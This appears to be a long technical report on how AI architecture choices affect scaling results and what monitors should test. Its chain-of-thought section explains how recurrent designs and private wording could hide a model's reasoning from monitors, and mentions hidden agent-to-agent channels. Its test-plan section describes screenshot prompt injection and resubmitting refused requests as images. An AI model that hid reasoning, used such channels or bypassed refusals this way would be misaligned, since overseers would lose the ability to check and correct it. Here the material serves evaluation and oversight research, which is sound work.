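E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. K sets the size of the reducible loss, which is everything above E, and γ sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. The researchers assumed the same E for both designs, because unpredictability is a property of the data, and estimated it at 0.403. They found γ = 0.378 without an encoder and 0.300 with one. By these estimates, the encoder-free models' reducible loss is about 15% higher than that of the models with an encoder at 10²¹ FLOP. The ratio of the first to the second falls by about 16% with every tenfold increase in compute, so the curves meet at roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

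The estimated crossover is 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²². Developers often train a smaller model on more tokens than is optimal because it costs less to run. At five times the optimal number of tokens, the projected crossover rises to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which still has an encoder, with roughly 1,000 times as much compute as the 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP estimate.

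Results varied by topic. Encoder-free models were behind on every topic within the tested range, but they were close to parity on science and mathematics (STEM), and the gap on charts was closing quickly. The projected crossovers for screenshots, text in images and captions come much later. Chen and colleagues suggest that a STEM question depends mostly on language and reasoning once the model has read a simple diagram, while a caption requires a rich representation of a natural image.

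Benchmark scores partly support this. Chen and colleagues tested models of six sizes on 11 benchmarks after about 100 billion training tokens, showing each model three solved examples first. The encoder-free models trailed by an average of 8.0 points at the smallest size, 11.4 at the next and 6.5 at the largest. At the largest size, the gap was 3.2 points on school science questions with images and 11.9 on questions about scanned documents. It was still 11.6 points on charts, so the projection from loss may be too optimistic for charts.

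Chen and colleagues also examined how a network without an encoder learns to process images. Its multimodal loss fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. During the drop, the share of attention on image tokens in layer 12 of one model rose from 0.217 to 0.645. They suggest that the slow start is a kind of deadlock. The training objective scores only text, so the network learns to process an image token only when text positions attend to it, but attending to image tokens does little to reduce the loss until they carry useful information. A pretrained encoder avoids this phase. After the drop, the early layers changed the image vectors much more than the same layers did in encoder-based models, which is further evidence that models without an encoder learn an implicit one.

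### Why the two studies disagree

The results most likely differ because of the encoders' earlier training. Apple's encoder was an extra stack of untrained layers, and adding it brought no clear benefit. Chen and colleagues' encoder, SigLIP 2, had already been trained on a large collection of images and text. They did not count the compute used for that training, even in a version of their analysis that included the compute for running and updating the encoder. Their encoder-based models therefore drew on more data and compute than the budgets indicate.

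Apple's experiments support this explanation. When Shukor and colleagues repeated their comparison with a pretrained encoder and language model, longer training allowed the encoder-free models to catch up on plain text and mixed documents, but catching up on captions was harder. Chen and colleagues also expect captions to be among the last areas where encoder-free models catch up. The TextVQA results support the explanation too. Apple's encoder-free model beat its encoder-based counterpart by 2.3 points, whereas the largest encoder-free model of Chen and colleagues trailed by 6.1.

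The studies' results even differ on model size. Apple's encoder-free models were best with fewer parameters than its encoder-based ones, while those of Chen and colleagues needed a larger main network. Earlier training can explain this too, because a pretrained encoder does work that the main network of an encoder-free model has to do itself. Chen and colleagues also used mixtures of experts and kept the encoder at one size, while Apple's main comparison used dense models and enlarged the encoder along with the rest.

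How developers train an encoder can matter more than whether they include one. Apple's researchers kept the architecture fixed and varied only the learning rate of a pretrained encoder. Average accuracy after tuning was 43.5% when the encoder learned at the same rate as the rest of the model and 54.1% when they froze it. Chen and colleagues trained their encoder jointly with the main network, so freezing it might have given the encoder-based models a larger lead and delayed the crossover.

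### Mixtures of experts

Sparse models gave a more consistent gain. Shukor and colleagues gave each layer eight experts and used one per token. These models had lower loss than dense ones with the same number of active parameters, although the advantage shrank as the models grew.

Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, tested a wider range of design choices in models that both read and generate images. They trained everything except a frozen image encoder from scratch, and the models usually had 1.5 billion active parameters. In one series they added design changes one at a time, keeping data, tokens and compute the same. They measured text performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 15 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. For images they used the DPG score, which measures how well a generated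 image follows a detailed prompt.

| Design, each row adding one change | Text perplexity (lower is better) | DPG score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward network per layer for everything | 15.93 | 0.45 |
| Separate feed-forward networks for text and images | 15.13 | 0.47 |
| SigLIP 2 as the image encoder | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of experts with a learned router | 12.49 | 0.63 |

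The encoder had the largest effect on image generation, and the mixture of experts had the largest effect on text. Separate networks for text and images lowered loss by about 0.05, and the mixture of experts lowered it by a further 0.19. In another comparison, at 10²¹ FLOP each, the dense multimodal model had a text perplexity of 13.3 and the mixture of experts had 12.3.

Keeping separate networks for text and images helped in this series, yet Apple found that assigning tokens by modality was worse than letting a router learn the assignment. The two findings are compatible because Tong and colleagues compared separate networks with a single shared network, while Apple compared them with a learned router. In the table, the shared network is worst, separate networks are better, and learned routing is best, which is consistent with both findings.

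A learned router can give text and images different amounts of capacity and let them share experts where that helps. Tong and colleagues found that their router devoted more experts to text than to images, especially in the early layers, and that the experts that handled images did so for both reading and generation. Reserving one always-active expert for text and one for images lowered perplexity only slightly, from 14.802 to 14.785.

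These comparisons hold computation per token equal, but not memory. Tong and colleagues' main mixture-of-experts models had 13.5 billion parameters in total, against 2.3 billion for the version with separate text and image networks. When the researchers kept 16 experts active and raised the total from 32 to 1,008, performance on text and images continued to improve. Part of the benefit therefore comes from extra parameters that are unused for most tokens.

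The results on image encoders also conflict with some existing designs. BAGEL uses one encoder to understand images and another to generate them, on the assumption that the tasks need different information. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, SigLIP 2 alone did better than a pair of encoders on both text perplexity and image generation. When they replaced the encoder with raw pixels, image generation got worse, but accuracy on questions about images fell comparatively little.

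### Is vision more data-hungry than language?

Tong and colleagues also calculated how developers should divide a growing compute budget, C, between a larger model and more data. The best model size grows as C^a and the best number of training tokens as C^b, where a and b add up to one. For language in dense models, they found a = 0.47 and b = 0.53, a nearly even split. For vision, they found a = 0.37 and b = 0.63, so more of the extra compute should go towards data.

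This difference becomes serious at large scale. The best number of tokens grows with model size N as N^(b/a), which is N^1.13 for language and N^1.70 for vision. The ratio of vision data to language data therefore grows as N^0.57. A developer who goes from one billion parameters to one trillion would need to raise that ratio 51-fold, so no single training plan for a dense model would suit both modalities.

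A mixture of experts reduces the problem. The data exponents in those models were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision, and the same calculation gives an increase of about 10-fold when active parameters rise a thousandfold. Architecture can thus change how much data of each kind a model needs, as well as how low its loss goes.

Not all studies find that vision needs more data. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained 268 mixture-of-experts runs on text, images and audio and found an even split for vision. Whether vision needs more data depends on what a model predicts and how images enter it.

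| Study and design | What the loss measures | Share of growth for size (a) | Share for data (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Removing noise from images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, MoE | Removing noise from images | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Chen and colleagues, pretrained encoder | Text about images | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, discrete image tokens | Image tokens and captions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
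| Shukor and colleagues, encoder-free | Image captions | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Chen and colleagues, encoder-free | Text about images | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The studies also measure size differently. Khandelwal and colleagues counted all parameters, including inactive ones, while Chen and colleagues used computation per token. Chen and colleagues also compared models with and without an encoder using the same measure, and found that removing the encoder moved the balance from data towards size. "Vision is data-hungry" therefore applies to generating images with a pretrained encoder, and developers of encoder-free models that only read images should not rely on it.

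### The same architecture with different data

Researchers can also hold the architecture constant and change the data. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of encoder-free models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Both models in each pair were trained on the same captions and documents in the same order, but one received real images and the other received blank padding in their place.

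Plain-text loss never differed by more than 0.13% between the two conditions. On text that accompanies images, the models without images had higher loss, and the gap grew from 3.35% at about 10¹⁹ FLOP to 8.09% at 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In the fitted trend, the gap doubles with every 15-fold increase in compute. A test with small models would therefore understate how much images help larger ones.

Training on images also helped with some text-only tasks. On spatial reasoning problems in plain text, the largest model scored 44.3% with image training and 39.9% without it. The most lasting gains were in locating objects, following routes and planning sequences of moves. On a test that requires a complete plan for stacking blocks, the scores were 27.6% with image training and 21.0% without it. Model size still mattered more, since scores on the spatial problems rose from 15.1% to 39.9% with size alone.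 The benefit of image training also varied between model sizes and was absent at one of the six.

Tong and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked models to predict what a robot would see next, given four camera frames and a movement. Earlier systems fed in the movement through dedicated components, but the researchers wrote it as ordinary text and left the architecture unchanged. A model trained on 50 billion tokens each of navigation data and general video did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. In another test with 200 billion tokens in total, performance was competitive even when only 1% of the data came from navigation. The models apparently learned most of what they needed from general data.

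The pattern was the same for questions about images. Training on 20 billion tokens of these questions plus 80 billion tokens of video, captions or plain text worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

Whether images interfere with language is less settled. Tong and colleagues found that training on equal amounts of text and video did not harm text prediction, but adding web images with captions made it slightly worse. They suspect the captions are the cause because their wording differs from ordinary text. The experiment by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. Both models in a pair saw the same captions, so any harm from captions would affect them equally, and the experiment showed that the images themselves did no harm.

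Khandelwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that text and images interfered with each other. They estimate that adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens. One difference is that their models also had to predict discrete image tokens. When the researchers separated image understanding from image generation, text data improved understanding but hurt generation. The interference may therefore come largely from requiring the models to generate images.

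Their formula also covers competition for capacity. A model with N parameters performs on one modality as if it had only

N_eff = N·e^(c(1 − h))

parameters, where h is that modality's share of the training tokens and c measures how much it suffers from sharing. The fitted values of c are −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio. For a modality that makes up 10% of the data, the model behaves as if it had 66% of its parameters for text, 47% for images and only 19% for audio. Two models with identical architectures can therefore differ greatly in how well they handle sound, simply because one developer used more text.

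Repeated data also complicates comparisons that hold data equal. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over the same images is worth 63% of a pass over new ones, a third 23% and a fifth only 3%. Five passes over 5 billion image tokens, recorded as 25 billion in the training log, are then worth roughly 10 billion new tokens. If two developers report the same number of tokens but only one repeated its images, they did not use equal data.

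### How far the fitted curves can reach

All these experiments are small by the standards of leading models, so a monitor who wants to apply them has to extrapolate. Apple's results show how badly this can go. Shukor and colleagues fitted the best loss at each budget with one curve for dense encoder-free models and another for mixtures of experts:

- Dense: L = 29.574 × C^−0.049
- Mixture of experts: L = 26.287 × C^−0.047

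The mixture of experts starts lower but improves a little more slowly, so dense models would eventually overtake it. Setting the two losses equal gives the crossing:

C^0.002 = 29.574/26.287 ≈ 1.125

C ≈ 1.125^500 ≈ 10^25.6

This is a few times the training compute of Kimi K2.5. A reader might conclude that the largest developers will soon return to dense models. But the power of 500 comes from dividing by the difference between the exponents, 0.002, and both exponents are rounded to three decimals. The true value of the first could be anywhere from 0.0485 to 0.0495, and that of the second from 0.0465 to 0.0475. The difference could then be as small as 0.001 or as large as 0.003:

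| Difference between exponents | Compute at the crossing |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | 10^17 FLOP |
| 0.0022 (using Apple's more exact dense exponent, 0.0492) | 10^23.3 FLOP |
| 0.002 | 10^25.6 FLOP |
| 0.001 | 10^51 FLOP |

Rounding alone thus leaves a range of 34 orders of magnitude for the crossing point. The experiments rule out the low end, since a crossing at 10¹⁷ FLOP would have put dense models ahead at every budget in the fit, but not the high end, which is far beyond any conceivable training run. Even within the tested range, the rounded curves are too coarse to measure the benefit of experts. At 10²⁰ FLOP they put the mixture of experts 2.5% ahead, but a rounding error of 0.0005 in one exponent changes the predicted loss by 2.3%.

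The formula also fails when extrapolated that far. The two curves cross at 10^25.6 FLOP, where both predict a loss of about 1.65. But Apple's researchers also fitted the same losses with a formula that includes a floor E, the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data. They estimated E at 1.90 for dense models and 2.16 for mixtures of experts. Both floors are above 1.65, so the crossing could never happen if those estimates are right. The estimates are uncertain, though, because E varied with a standard deviation of 0.34 when the researchers refitted the formula to random resamples of their runs.

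The crossover that Chen and colleagues project for encoder-free models is much better supported. Their curves' exponents differ by 0.078, which is 39 times the difference between Apple's, and changing that by 0.001 would move the crossover by only about 2%. They also extrapolate by a factor of six, whereas Apple's crossover is thousands of times beyond its largest runs. When they changed the assumed floor by up to 10% up or down, the crossover stayed between 4.8 × 10²¹ and 9.0 × 10²¹ FLOP. They also fitted the curves to the smaller budgets and predicted the loss at a budget 2.5 times larger, with an error of 0.01% for the encoder-free models and 2.19% for the encoder-based ones.

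The 80% interval accounts only for the scatter of six points per design around the fitted curve. It assumes that the curves keep their shape, that both designs share a floor, and that the encoder stays at 400 million parameters. A developer who enlarged or improved the encoder could delay the crossover, perhaps indefinitely.

Extrapolating a short way beyond the fitted runs has worked well elsewhere. Apple's formula predicted the loss of models with 8 billion parameters, about twice the size of the largest in the fit, with an average error of 0.55%. Khandelwal and colleagues predicted nine losses from three new runs, the largest with 12.6 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and eight of the predictions were within 2.6%. The exception was the text loss of a finished text model that they then trained mostly on images and audio. They also used their formula to plan a model with 120 billion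 parameters and 15 trillion training tokens across all three modalities, about 100 times as many as in their largest fitted run. They warn that their coefficients depend on their tokenizers, data and type of model.

A projected crossing is therefore most credible when the curves have clearly different slopes and the crossing is close to the tested budgets. Apple's curves meet neither condition, so they give no reason to expect dense models to overtake mixture-of-experts models. The projection by Chen and colleagues meets both. Training a matched pair of models at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, 20 times their largest budget, would test it.

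## What can an architectural change tell a monitor to look for?

A monitor can use an architectural change to decide which tests to run on a new model, sometimes months before the model exists, but not to predict how the model will score. This is most useful when the new design removes a known limit, such as how much text a model can practically process or how much reasoning it can do without writing out its steps.

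### What a model can take in and produce

Architecture is most firmly linked to ability through the kinds of input and output a model can handle. If a model's last layer gives probabilities only for text tokens, it can't generate an image by itself, and if nothing in the network converts sound into vectors, it can't process audio.

A product built on a model that outputs only text can still return pictures by sending a written request to a separate image generator. Suppose a user wants the bus in a street photograph repainted and everything else left alone. The language model has vectors for every patch of the photograph, but the generator receives only the written request, unless the software also sends it the file. A model that generates images itself can use those vectors directly.

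Tools weaken the limit further. Kimi K3 answers only in text, and Moonshot does not list audio among its inputs. Yet Moonshot's launch post describes how K3 edited its own teaser video from 56 source clips, with cuts timed to the beat of the soundtrack. K3 presumably used audio software to find the beats and video software to join the clips.

How much a model gains from tools depends heavily on training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the model card for K3's predecessor, states that K2.6 has the same architecture as Kimi K2.5. It also reports both models' scores on visual tests, with and without the ability to run Python code.

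| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with Python | K2.6 alone | K2.6 with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision (basic visual skills) | 36.5 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
| MathVision (mathematics with diagrams) | 84.2 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) | 78.5 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 80.1 |

Using Python raised K2.5's BabyVision score by 4 points and K2.6's by nearly 29. According to *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot had already taught the earlier model to process images with code, starting with text-only examples. That model can, for example, estimate an object's size by converting the picture to black and white and counting pixels. K2.6 apparently learned to use such methods much better, with no change to the network.

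A monitor should therefore record a system's tools alongside its modalities and test the system with and without those tools. Published designs have also given little warning of new output modalities in closed models. OpenAI showed images generated by GPT-4o in May 2024, the same month Meta's researchers published Chameleon, and released the image generation feature in March 2025. The ten months of notice came entirely from OpenAI's announcement.

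### Listening while speaking

Older voice assistants chain together a speech recognizer, a language model and a speech synthesizer. The delays from each step add up to seconds, the transcript loses the speaker's tone, and the system has to detect that the user has finished before it can answer.

Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, handles both sides of a spoken conversation in one network. It divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds. In each frame it takes in tokens for the user's audio and produces tokens for its own, which may be silence. Because both streams run continuously, the user can interrupt and Moshi can murmur agreement while it listens. Kyutai puts the theoretical delay at 160 milliseconds, or two frames. The first is needed to collect the sound, and the second is added because the model produces fine acoustic detail a frame late. In practice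 the delay is about 200 milliseconds, close to the usual gap between speakers in human conversation.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni also answers quickly, but its design is different. One part, the Thinker, generates the answer, and another, the Talker, begins turning it into speech before the Thinker has finished. Alibaba gives a theoretical delay of 234 milliseconds before the first sound. But the model takes turns with the user and has no second stream for listening while it talks. A short delay is therefore poor evidence that a model can listen and talk at the same time. A better test is to talk over the model, or to say "mm-hm" in the middle of its sentence, and see whether it responds sensibly.

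These models show that one network can hold a live conversation. Such a network might also be better at persuading or deceiving people over the telephone, but a monitor would have to test that with human listeners. The design does point to one specific safety problem, which is how to filter speech without delaying it. At 150 words a minute, a person speaks half a word in 200 milliseconds, so a filter that waits for a full sentence would remove the advantage in speed. Evaluators should check what happens when a harmful answer begins partway through a harmless one.

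The published designs came too late to serve as a warning of live speech. OpenAI demonstrated it with GPT-4o in May 2024, with an average delay of 320 milliseconds. Siyu An and colleagues date Moshi to September 2024 and Qwen3-Omni to September 2025.

### Longer inputs and longer tasks

Hybrid attention replaces most of a model's growing cache with a memory of fixed size, which makes long inputs cheaper to process. The saving matters most for agents, which reread their whole history at every step. An agent that takes 1,000 steps and reads 500,000 tokens at each one processes 500 million input tokens, which would cost $1,500 at K3's launch price of $3 per million. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million for tokens its servers have already processed, and reports that over 90% of input in programming work qualifies. At exactly 90%, the average price is 0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3 = $0.57 per million,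 and the job costs $285. Moonshot credits its attention design and this caching for the low price, although providers also cache text for models with ordinary attention.

Efficient attention would be of little use if the model could no longer find information in the text. *Kimi Linear*, the paper that introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), compared a hybrid of KDA and full attention with alternatives, including full attention alone, after training each model on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored highest, at 84.3, on RULER, a long-context benchmark, with inputs of 128,000 tokens. KDA appears less reliable without full-attention layers. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested retrieval of planted facts from texts of only about 2,000 tokens. On the hardest of four tasks, a model with ordinary attention scored between 89 and 99 in four variants, while one with KDA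 scored between 2 and 79.

The evidence that a model built for long inputs will also do better on long tasks is weaker. K3 scored 42 on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, compared with 13 for the open model GLM-5.2 and 14 for GPT-5.5. Moonshot also had K3 design a small chip in a single 48-hour run. But Claude Opus 4.8, whose architecture Anthropic has not disclosed, scored 40 on SWE-Marathon. K2.6, which has no KDA and a quarter of K3's context window, had already worked on one programming project for more than 12 hours. Moonshot also changed the training, which included reinforcement learning on agent sessions of up to a million tokens, according to the abstract of its technical report on K3.

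Software can also stand in for a long context. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, K3 scored 90.4 when it kept everything in its million-token window and 91.2 when software condensed the history each time it reached 300,000 tokens, according to the K3 model card. So a model with an old design and good memory software can attempt long tasks, just as a text-only model with tools can make a video.

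KDA gave outsiders about nine months of notice.

| Event | Date | Time since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot publishes *Kimi Linear* and a 48-billion-parameter open model | October 2025 | — |
| Moonshot offers K3 in its apps and to developers | 16 July 2026 | 8.5 months |
| Moonshot publishes K3's weights | 27 July 2026 | 9 months |
| Another developer reports using KDA in AliceAI | November 2026 | About a year |

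The link between Kimi Linear and K3 was unusually direct. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. Anyone who read the 2025 Kimi Linear paper could have started building million-token tests immediately.

The length of the warning depends on the starting point, though. Researchers proposed linear attention in 2020 and the correction step that KDA uses in 2021. A monitor who had issued a warning then would have waited five years, through the brief enthusiasm for Mamba and StripedHyena. A working model of moderate size from a developer with the resources to scale it up is a better reason to issue a warning than a new equation.

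### Reasoning that leaves no text

Many current models write out a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have an automated system read it and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explained why this works and how a new architecture could stop it from working. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations.

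Their argument starts from how information moves in a transformer. While the model computes one token, information passes upward from layer to layer, and attention lets each position draw on earlier positions at the same level. Only the token the model has just written carries a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. In a model with 60 layers, a line of reasoning that needs more than about 60 successive steps therefore has to pass through text. For hard enough tasks, the text is working memory that the model needs, as well as an account of its thinking.

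Two families of design loosen this constraint. In the first, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model feeds its final vector back to the first layer in place of a word. If a 60-layer model does this 100 times before writing, it performs 6,000 consecutive layers of computation without producing any text to read. The second, recurrent depth, runs some layers several times per token, which allows more hidden reasoning between words but still limits it.

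At least one leading model, GPT-6 Astra, uses recurrent depth, though OpenAI's researchers say only to a limited extent. Korbak and colleagues had named the technique as a risk 14 months before the September 2026 leak about Astra, citing work by Geiping and colleagues from early 2025. Monitors therefore had good notice that some developer might adopt it, but no indication of which developer or when.

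Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) appeared within days of the leak. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, wants companies to report their models' opaque serial depth, a proxy for how much serial reasoning a model can do without verbalizing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind devised the measure. Outside evaluators would verify the numbers, interviewing staff if necessary, so a company would not have to publish its design. The reports would also cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood warns that the measure could miss hidden conversations between agents that pass parts of their caches to one another, because these exchanges may add little depth.

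The measure also helps separate harmful from harmless recurrence. K3's KDA layers should add far less serial reasoning than a loop from the top layer to the bottom, although they carry a hidden state from token to token and so may sound like the designs Korbak and colleagues feared. The state stays inside its own layer, and each update is a linear function of the previous state, so software can calculate long runs of updates largely in parallel. This conclusion about serial reasoning follows from the equations, and nobody appears to have measured it in K3.

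An ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of serial reasoning without writing text. That limit is established, but several further steps in the argument are inferences. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe harms probably require long reasoning, though they call this an open question. They also note that a model could use words with private meanings, or write harmless text while the incriminating reasoning takes place elsewhere.

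Readability can also change without a change in architecture. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and the question length at which the best models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Evaluators can use this trend to test closed models. If a successor released a year after GPT-5.5 reached 12 minutes on this measure, rather than the six minutes expected from the trend, they would have reason to ask what had changed inside it.

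Other follow-ups concern training. OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their chains of thought when asked to, which suggests they would also struggle to hide something there. Larger models had somewhat more control, and models with more post-training had less. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can make reasoning more informative by training for it directly, though how well the gains survive further training is unknown. The safest reading is that training strongly affects how much of its reasoning a model hides, within a limit set by its architecture.

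Evaluators can check the text itself with little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a general-purpose language model to grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies run standard tests of this kind and publish the results in model cards.

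### A test plan for Kimi K3

The move from K2.6 to K3 shows how a monitor can turn a list of design changes into tests. K3 was released less than three months after K2.6, which Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026) dates to 20 April.

| Design choice | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest input | 262,144 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens | Add retrieval at 500,000 and a million tokens; add longer agent tasks |
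| Attention | MLA in all 61 layers | KDA in 69 layers, MLA in 24 | Rerun retrieval at every length, with many similar facts |
| Position information | Encoded in attention | No separate encoding | Add questions about the order of events |
| Number of layers | 61 | 93 | Rerun tests without written reasoning |
| Parameters (active) | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Rerun tests of factual and hazardous knowledge |
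| Image encoder | MoonViT, 400 million | MoonViT-V2, 401 million | Rerun visual computer use and safety tests with images |
| Links between layers | Running total | Attention Residuals | General benchmarks are enough |
| Output | Text | Text | Rerun tests with tools |

The retrieval tests need the most care. Up to 262,144 tokens, evaluators can give both models the same texts and attribute a drop in accuracy to something in the new model. Beyond that length, they can only measure whether K3's accuracy falls as the text grows. Finding a single odd sentence in a long document is too easy a test, since the KDA model in the recall study did it 99% of the time. Planting hundreds of similar facts, such as account numbers with nearly identical names, puts more strain on a fixed-size memory.

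Long agent tasks should also test safety. An evaluator can give K3 a rule at the start, such as never deleting files without asking, and then give it a reason to break the rule 800,000 tokens later. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. It attributes this to the emphasis on long tasks in training, so a monitor who read only about the architecture would have missed this reason to run the test.

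K3 can use a computer by reading screenshots and operating programs. The new encoder may have changed what it detects on a screen, and the longer context holds about four times as many screenshots. Evaluators should rerun standard tasks and add hostile ones, such as a web page with an image that contains an instruction to transfer money. They should also take requests that K3 refuses as text and submit them as photographs of the same words, because K3 may not refuse them in that form.

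The increase from 61 to 93 layers raises the amount of reasoning K3 could do between words by up to about half. Moonshot's service always has K3 write out its reasoning before it answers, so evaluators would need the published weights to test K3 without written reasoning.

A prominent architectural change, such as Attention Residuals, may not need its own test. The method changes how a layer combines the results of earlier layers, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that it does not affect which parts of the text a model attends to. Raschka describes a small, consistent improvement for about 4% more training cost.

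In Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November 2026, the 24 full-attention layers no longer attend to the whole input. A learned component selects at most 2,048 positions for each query, or one in 512 when the input is a million tokens long. This suggests revising the monitoring plan to include questions whose answers depend on more than 2,048 scattered positions, such as how many of 5,000 invoices are unpaid.

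### Why not simply test every model?

The scores of Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K3 support part of the case for running every test on every model and ignoring its design.

| Test | K2.5 | K2.6 (same architecture) | K3 (new architecture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (visual computer use) | 63.3 | 73.1 | 84.8 |
| APEX-Agents (long professional tasks) | 11.5 | 27.9 | 41.0 |
| BabyVision with Python | 40.5 | 68.5 | 85.7 |
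| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 30.1 | 34.7 | 43.5 |

On APEX-Agents and BabyVision, the gain from K2.5 to K2.6 was larger than the gain from K2.6 to K3, although only K3 had a new design. The comparison is rough, because scores become harder to raise near the top and some test conditions differed. Still, a monitor who waited for an architectural change before testing would have missed K2.6's large improvement in April 2026. Every major release therefore needs a core set of tests, even if its architecture hasn't changed.

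Evaluators can't test everything. When the British and American government institutes examined K3, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of cyber tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after launch and four days before Moonshot published the weights. With so little time, evaluators have to choose which tests to run, and they can only choose from tests that already exist. Written questions can't show how a model handles interruptions in speech, and somebody has to build a million-token test before the first million-token model arrives.

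One of the institutes' tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, is the kind a monitor would have chosen based on K3's design. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On a second test, which required working exploits of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32% but never gained full control of the target program. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task. A monitor could not have predicted these results from K3's 69 KDA layers and million-token context.

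Direct testing is least able to replace knowledge of a model's design when the model's reasoning is hidden. Evaluators often read a model's chain of thought to check whether a test was valid, for instance whether the model remembered the answer or realized it was being tested. Korbak and colleagues caution that this text can look harmless if the model can do the harmful reasoning internally. To judge how far to trust a harmless-looking transcript from GPT-6 Astra, an evaluator would need to know how much computation the model does between words, which OpenAI has not published.

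## How much of AI progress comes from architecture?

Architecture accounts for a large part of the efficiency that language models have gained since 2012, but most of that comes from the move to the transformer in 2017. Since then, growth in compute and better data have probably contributed more than new architectures. All these estimates are rough because researchers have to infer causes from old models that differ in many ways at once, or from experiments far smaller than a commercial training run.

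### Compute and everything else

Researchers usually divide AI progress into growth in training compute and algorithmic progress, which is most papers' term for everything that lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. Algorithmic progress includes architecture, but also optimizers (the rules for updating weights during training), the balance between model size and data, and often data quality.

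Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They worked at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University, and used results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and assumed that each year of better methods acts like extra parameters and extra data:

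N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are yearly rates of improvement estimated from the data. Compute is roughly 6ND, so the two rates add together. Each year, a developer with a fixed compute budget gains as much as if that budget had grown by a factor of e^(a+b).

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. Because gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them in orders of magnitude. Better methods account for 4.3 orders of magnitude (42%) and compute for 6 (58%). A second calculation, which averaged each factor's contribution to lower loss, attributed 60% to 95% of the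 improvement to compute.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's contribution by assuming that it lowers the loss by a fixed proportion. They found a 7.2-fold gain in compute efficiency, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of progress.

The method has trouble separating the effects of size and design, because newer models were usually both larger and better designed. The researchers compared a 2016 LSTM, an older type of network, with a 2018 transformer. Using their main model, they attributed 79% of the improvement to the larger number of parameters and only 21% to better methods, although the whole architecture had changed. The method also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. No pair of models in the collection showed a gain of even 10,000, let alone 22,000.

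Another problem with the 2024 estimate is its assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by someone who worked on the estimate, accepts that this could be a serious flaw. With updated data, the interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

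### Taking the innovations out again

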